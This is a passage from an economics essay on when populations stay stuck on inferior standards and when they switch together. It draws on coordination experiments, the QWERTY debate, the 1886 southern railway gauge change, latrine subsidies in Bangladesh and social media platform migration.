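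Half of the mistakes in Newton and Angus's model happen to match the best response, so a deviation rate of 4% corresponds to an ε of about 0.08, and Lim and Neary's average of 7.6% corresponds to about 0.15. Both are closer to the ε = 0.1 simulations, which gave the clearer evidence of a slowdown, than to the ε = 0.01 simulations.

### Two mistakes on a ring

The closest test of whether a couple of mistakes can move a whole population is an experiment in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020). It placed 20 people on a virtual ring for 150 rounds, with each person linked to the two nearest people on either side. People in alternate seats preferred opposite colours. Each person earned one unit for every neighbour with the same colour, plus a bonus P for choosing their preferred colour.

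If everyone chooses their preferred colour, each person matches two of their four neighbours and nobody wants to change. When P = 1, a person changes colour once three neighbours use the other one. If two people in neighbouring seats of the same type change by mistake at the same time, each gives the other that third neighbour, so both keep the new colour. The next person of their type on each side then also has three such neighbours and follows, and the change spreads round the ring. When P = 3, a person changes only if all four neighbours use the other colour, so the same two mistakes die out.

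All three groups with a bonus of P = 1 ended up on a single colour, and none of the three with P = 3 did. If everyone had played best responses without mistakes, all six groups would have stayed divided. Under the logit rule that Mäs and Helbing fitted to their data (β = 1.5), someone in the divided state errs about 18% of the time when P = 1, because the mistake loses them one unit, and about 1% of the time when P = 3, because it loses them three. The experiment confirms that the theory of mistakes can predict which populations will move, but a population that needs rare mistakes to move might still do so after far more than 150 rounds. In a second experiment, with 140 people and a different pattern of links, systematic deviations led to outcomes that random ones would not have produced.

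### Does the shape of the network show up?

Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, compared two networks of 20 people in which each person had five neighbours. One network had random links, and the other consisted of four cliques of five, with each person having four neighbours in the clique and one outside, as in the two circles of five from the earlier sections. Matching on the better option paid 5 and matching on the safer one paid 3. In a mismatch, the player on the better option got 1 and the other got 4, so the better option is the best response when more than two thirds of one's neighbours use it.

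Simulated players who always took the best response used the better option about 31 percentage points less often on the random network than on the cliques. Real players used it about equally often on both. More than 80% chose it in the first period, which is above the threshold, and most never left it. Only two of the eight runs on the cliques ended with some cliques settled on each option. People became gradually more likely to choose the better option as more of their neighbours did, and they tended to repeat their previous choice. When Antonioni and colleagues gave the simulated players these two tendencies, the difference between the networks disappeared in the simulations too.

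This is some evidence against strong network effects, but it comes from populations that started on the good side, so nobody had to escape from B. Other experiments on small networks have had mixed results. Antonioni and colleagues report that Keser and co-authors saw players on a ring settle on the safer option, while players who all interacted with one another more often reached the better one. They also report that Cassar found slightly more efficient play on "small-world" networks, which have many closed triangles and a few long-distance links, but they doubt the difference is statistically meaningful.

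### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments varies how many connected people on a network may switch together, and no published experiment seems to. Cooper and colleagues varied who could talk, but only in pairs. Feri and colleagues compared individuals with teams of one fixed size. Centola and colleagues varied the size of a group, but its members did not respond to incentives.

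The square lattice would suit such an experiment, because Newton and Angus's theory makes opposite predictions for different values of α. Waiting for two mistakes to happen in the right places could take too long, so the experimenters could create the first adopters themselves. For example, 36 people could sit on a six-by-six lattice whose opposite edges are joined, all using B. The experimenters would pay four people in a square to use A for a few rounds, then let them choose freely. In each round, anyone could propose a change to a connected group up to the size limit, and the change would happen only if everyone in the group accepted.

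If everyone follows the model and nobody errs, the square should fare as follows.

| α | Individuals only | Groups of up to 2 | Groups of up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Stays as it is | Disappears | Disappears |
| 1.7 | Stays as it is | Grows to cover the lattice | Grows or disappears, depending on who agrees first |
| 2.2 | Stays as it is | Grows to cover the lattice | Grows to cover the lattice |

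The top row shows the conservative effect and the bottom row the reforming one. A useful check would be to start with a three-by-three block at α = 1.2. No group should be able to break up that block, so if it also collapsed, the cause would probably be something other than the incentive to go back together, such as discouragement. Another check would be to start with everyone on B at α = 2.2 and see whether any four people discover the switch without help. Each would earn 4.4 instead of 4, a small reward for organising it.

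With real participants, between one and three of the 36 would deviate by mistake in each round, at the error rates measured so far. Those who adopted by mistake near the square could help it grow even without an agreement. Larger payments would make such errors rarer, if Mäs and Helbing are right that people make fewer errors when errors cost them more. Some pairs at α = 1.2 might also refuse to go back because they expect others to join them, as Andreoni's students seem to have done. The proposals they rejected would show how common this is.

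Six groups for each of the nine cells would take 1,944 people, nearly twice as many as Andreoni and colleagues recruited. Keeping only the top and bottom rows, with individuals and groups of up to four, would take 864 people and still show whether the effect of groups changes sign.

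## Whether inferior standards last in real markets

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether real markets get stuck on inferior standards. The argument began with a typewriter keyboard.

### The keyboard

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when someone struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout now called QWERTY. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985), the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rivals without typebars soon appeared. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines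 began offering QWERTY as an option.

David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that most offices had. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could change keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David concludes that competition led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system", and that separate decisions have been enough to keep it there.

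W. Brian Arthur, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), modelled the role of chance in technology adoption. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, some inclined to one technology and some to the other, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose 60% of new typists lean towards the better layout, but once either layout is four typists ahead, everyone who arrives later chooses it. The worse layout wins about one time in six, and one layout gains the decisive lead after 13 typists on average. Nobody in this model changes technology, so it explains how a population can adopt the worse standard but not whether its members could leave together.

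Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak layout, which was patented in 1932 and is the usual candidate for a better one. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which Dvorak's efficiency repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that August Dvorak was himself the Navy's expert on such studies. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) lists three typing studies they cite, in which Dvorak was 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, far below the 20% to 40% that Apple's advertising promised in the 1980s. It adds that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873.

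If these figures are right, Dvorak's advantage is so small that QWERTY is a poor example of costly lock-in. QWERTY is also no longer a good example of a coordination problem, because a typist with a personal computer can change layouts alone. The Apple IIc already had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak. Those who stay with QWERTY probably expect too little gain to justify retraining. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue more broadly in *Hidden in plain sight* that many things that look stuck are only changing slowly, which makes true lock-in hard to identify.

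Liebowitz and Margolis, quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, also offer video recorders as a counterexample. Betamax had a two-year head start, but VHS, whose tapes recorded for longer, soon overtook it, so an early lead need not decide the outcome. However, most people who bought VHS in those years were presumably buying their first recorder, so the case provides little evidence about whether existing users can switch together.

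### The reply as a claim about coalitions

Liebowitz and Margolis's second argument would apply even if QWERTY were worse. Whoever stands to gain from a change has a reason to organise it. The maker of a better keyboard could lend machines or pay for training, and the larger the keyboard's advantage, the larger the profit from doing so.

This means that the limit k on coalition size is not fixed. If enough is at stake, somebody will pay to bring a larger group together or compensate the first adopters for their losses. To see what that might cost, suppose that in the ten-player game, where everyone is linked, the maker of A recruits just enough people for the others to start following, one per period, and covers the recruits' losses until they earn as much as they did on B.

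| Advantage of A (α) | Recruits needed | Total compensation | Population's gain per period once all use A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4 | 26.4 | 63 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 60 | 9 |

At α = 1.7 the change repays its cost in under half a period, but at α = 1.1 it takes almost seven, even if the maker could collect the entire gain. Liebowitz and Margolis are therefore right that large mistakes are easier to correct than small ones.

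Their argument assumes that the organiser can charge for the improvement, which is difficult if nobody owns the better standard. An employer who retrained typists would have paid the cost and lost much of the gain when they changed jobs, and David notes that the wartime Navy, not an ordinary employer, tried it. The organiser also has to find the recruits and keep them from going back. With 1,000 people all linked to one another and α = 1.1, the organiser would need 476 recruits. The owner of B, if there is one, can also spend money to keep people from switching.

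### Firms that know each other's preferences

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that an industry never stays on an old standard by mistake if its firms have identical preferences and know it.

The proof works backwards from the last player. Suppose the ten players decide in a fixed order, each has one chance to switch, and nobody can switch back. If the first nine have moved to A, the tenth will follow. The ninth player knows this, and so will also move if the first eight have. Repeating this reasoning back to the first player shows that everyone else will follow a move to A, so the first player makes it. No coalition has to form, but every player has to look ahead and trust the others to do the same. The short-sighted players of the basic game would all stay on B.

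The result can fail when firms are unsure of each other's preferences. Suppose each of two firms would gain between −1 and 1 if both moved. Every value is equally likely, and each firm knows only its own. If only one moves, both lose 0.5, so a firm will follow the other unless following would lose it more than 0.5. A firm that would gain more than about 0.31 moves first. One that would gain less waits, because moving first risks ending up alone. When both firms would gain, both wait about one time in ten, and the industry stays on the old standard.

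Talking solves this problem, much as the poll did for Andreoni's students, but Farrell and Saloner show that it can create another. Suppose one firm would gain 0.4 if both switched and the other would lose 0.3. If they don't talk, the first firm switches and the second follows, for a combined gain of 0.1. If the second firm says beforehand that it opposes the change, the first faces an even chance of switching alone, so it doesn't switch.

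### A laboratory market with four traders

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested platform lock-in with 80 participants in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). According to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, groups of four chose between two platforms over 15 periods. One platform, usually the inferior one, had a monopoly for the first third of that time. Every market ended up on a single platform, never the inferior one. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

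Markets of four people are limited evidence for that conclusion, because each participant was a quarter of the population, all four could switch at the same moment, and nobody had spent years learning to use the old platform.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students and obtained the same result. Each market had two pairs of traders, like two buyers and two sellers, and traders did best on a platform with both members of the other pair and no rival. In one version, each trader earned 9 after fees if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one. They then raised the payment for being on the worse platform with both members of the other pair and no rival from 13 to 24. This did not change anyone's best response, because a trader in that position already wanted to stay. Yet the better platform's share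 fell below 30% in the last ten periods, compared with over 80% for most of that time under the original payoffs.

An inferior platform that started with a monopoly also kept some advantage. Its head start made participants about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform with the higher payment and 9 points less likely without it, though the second figure is less certain. These markets did not lock in, however. With the higher payment, participants changed platform 27% of the time in the final set of periods, against 4% with the original payoffs. The experiments therefore undermine Hossain and Morgan's confidence that the better platform always wins, but they do not provide an example of QWERTY-style lock-in.

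### Thirteen thousand miles in 36 hours

The best-documented joint switch was the change of railway gauge in the American South in 1886. In the early 1880s most track there had rails five feet apart, while nearly all the rest of the country used 4 feet 8.5 inches. Where the two gauges met, workers had to unload freight or hoist each car and change its wheel assemblies. On 31 May railways across the South stopped their trains, and over the next 36 hours teams of workers moved one rail inwards on 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run through.

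The railways that changed gauge were running a cartel. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) shows that members of the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, founded in 1875 to fix prices, agreed on the change at their convention in July 1885 and settled the details in February 1886.

Few of these railways could have gained by converting alone. A railway at the border would only have moved the break in gauge to the other end of its own line. One in the interior would have added a second break and lost money. The Illinois Central had already converted separately in 1881 and the Mobile & Ohio in 1885, which Gross's model can explain if the towns on their own lines provided enough traffic. The others could gain only by converting together as a chain of connected lines starting at the border.

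The cartel's members had to pay for the gauge conversion before they benefited from it, and it cost at least $1.2 million in total. One company spent about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so those savings alone would have covered its spending in less than two years. In Gross's model, railways that competed on price would have passed the savings on to their customers and never recovered the cost, so they would not have converted together. The cartel gave its members a place to meet, and it also kept prices up.

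It also disciplined its members by stationing agents to record traffic and requiring each member to deposit 20% of its revenue, and it denied through traffic to railways that refused to join. These rules were meant to protect prices. The gauge agreement needed less enforcement, because a railway that kept the old gauge after its neighbours converted would have cut itself off from them.

The railways gained largely at the expense of others. On the shorter routes between northern ports and southern cities, the share of freight that went entirely by rail rose from 40% to 56%. This traffic came from steamships, some of which belonged to the same cartel. Prices did not fall, and total shipments did not rise measurably through 1890. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway, had risen 17 percentage points more than the market trend predicted, but shares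 in railways in the interior made no similar gain.

Gross thinks patient railways might eventually have converted without a cartel, though perhaps later and on a smaller scale. The episode also gives David's side some support. Engineers tend to consider a wider gauge better for speed, stability and capacity, so the South moved from a gauge that was arguably better technically to one that connected with more track. A cartel covering one region could end an incompatibility but couldn't move the whole country off the narrower gauge.

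### Neighbours and latrines

Reich gives latrines as a leading case for joint decisions, since a household benefits more from one when its neighbours have them too. A large trial in rural Bangladesh modestly supports this idea. Mobarak, Levinsohn and Guiteras (2019), in *Demand Estimation with Strategic Complementarities*, studied all 18,254 households in 380 neighbourhoods, about 48 in each. In some villages, public lotteries gave poorer households vouchers that cut the price of latrine parts from $48 to $12. The researchers varied the share of eligible households that won vouchers in each neighbourhood.

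| Share of eligible households with vouchers | None | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible households with a hygienic latrine | 24.0% | 33.5% | 40.4% | 42.0% |

Part of this increase comes from more people facing a lower price. But both winners and losers of the voucher lottery were more likely to build a latrine when more of their neighbours had won.

The organisers had also brought residents together to discuss open defecation, which is about as close to a coalition as a field trial gets. *Encouraging sanitation investment in the developing world* (Guiteras, Levinsohn and Mobarak, 2015) reports that in villages with meetings but no vouchers, latrine ownership rose by only 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The meetings didn't commit anyone to building a latrine or make latrines cheaper.

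These neighbourhoods may not have been locked in at all. In the 2019 model, a household's log odds of adopting a latrine rise by γ times the share of its neighbours who have one. A neighbourhood can have two stable levels of adoption only if γ is above 4, which would make a household's odds at least 55 times as high when all its neighbours have latrines as when none do. Mobarak and colleagues describe the influence they measured as relatively small and saw no sign of two stable levels. Price seems to have been the main obstacle, so the model predicts that a fixed budget raises adoption more when spent on small subsidies for many households than on large ones for a few.

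The researchers gave well-connected households better odds in some lotteries, but this did not make their neighbours more likely to adopt latrines. Adoption by people of low social standing had more influence, and the researchers think this is because it made others ashamed to go on without a latrine.

### Users who would rather everyone left

Some social media users may want to leave, but only if others leave too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which college students' answers affected their payment. In a 2023 version of the study, users needed to be paid an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed on it. Yet the same users would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate it. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

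If a campus without TikTok is worth zero to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −28, and being the only one not using it is worth −28 − 59 = −87. In the basic game, people stay because the old technology is useful while others are on it. TikTok users also stay because being the only one missing is worse than if the platform had never existed.

If the loss from being off TikTok is proportional to the share of contacts still on it, leaving together is worthwhile once 87 times that share is below 28, so about two thirds of each member's contacts would have to leave at the same time. A few friends could manage this only if they hardly used TikTok with anyone else, and nobody outside a paid experiment can offer to remove a whole campus. An agreement to leave would probably also be fragile, because members can reopen their accounts in a moment and the others may not notice.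 *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), presents the case to policymakers. The evidence comes from students, so older users may feel differently.

People leave platforms in large numbers, though often only partly. Bluesky, a rival to Twitter (now X), grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to over 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), which also reports that existing social ties shaped an earlier movement to Mastodon. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) tracks 276,431 academics who were active on Twitter between 2023 and early 2025 and links them to their Bluesky accounts. It attributes the movement to simple contagion, in which contact with one adopter can be enough. The adoption threshold, by contrast, requires a certain share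 of a person's contacts to have adopted.

Keeping both accounts could explain why so little is enough. Suppose m of a user's contacts have added A while keeping B. Adding A improves each of those links from 1 to α, so it is worthwhile when (α − 1)m exceeds the cost of running a second account. With α = 1.5 and a cost of 0.4, one contact is enough, so users can add A without forming a group or promising each other anything. If users had to give up B to adopt A, each would need 40% of their contacts to have switched.

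Abandoning B saves a user 0.4 but loses them a full unit for each contact who uses only B, so in this example they keep the old account until the last such contact has joined A. A platform can therefore lose much of its conversation and still keep most of its accounts.

### Links that other people maintain

Another reason to stay is that other people control some of a user's links. A user chooses whom to follow or call, but has little say over who follows or calls them. *Lock-in through passive connections* (Cui and Weidenholzer, 2018) studies a population in which each person can maintain only a limited number of links but also benefits from the links that others maintain to them.

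Suppose a user on B maintains q links, and p other people, all on B, maintain links to that user. Staying on B and linking to other B users pays p + q. A user who switches can redirect the q links to people on A, which pays αq, but loses the benefit of the other p. Switching alone therefore pays only if

α ≥ 1 + p/q.

With α = 1.5, a user who maintains four links will switch alone if at most two people maintain links to them. Users with the most incoming links are the hardest to move, even though they can choose new contacts. A coalition helps only if it includes people who maintain links to its other members. If five people maintain links to the user in this example, the user breaks even when two of the five also switch.

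Cui and Weidenholzer illustrate the effect with seven people who maintain one link each and choose between a better option and a safer one. Three use the better option. Each of the other four has one incoming link from another person on the safer option, and none of them wants to change. In the payoffs above they would need α to be at least 2. The arrangement can still unravel, because if one of the four, who is indifferent, redirects a link to another member of the group, the person who loses that link no longer has a reason to stay with the safer option and switches.

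The holdouts are secure only when they are all linked to one another. With q links each, n holdouts have nq links to cover n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so n can be at most 2q + 1. Up to three people can hold out with one link each, and up to eleven with five. Cui and Weidenholzer offer this as one reason why old and new standards coexist. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) describes lasting incompatibility as common, with cases that include modems and instant messaging.

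Bluesky's starter packs, the subject of *Who Belongs Together?*, address this kind of lock-in. A starter pack is a list of accounts that a newcomer can follow in one step, so the people on the list regain an audience without having to persuade each follower to move. Cui and Weidenholzer cite an older case of lock-in, the many systems of weights and measures, some used only in a single village, that coexisted for thousands of years. A trader who adopted a better system alone would have lost the customers who still used the old one, and the local systems disappeared only when whole countries began changing to the metric system in the 1800s.
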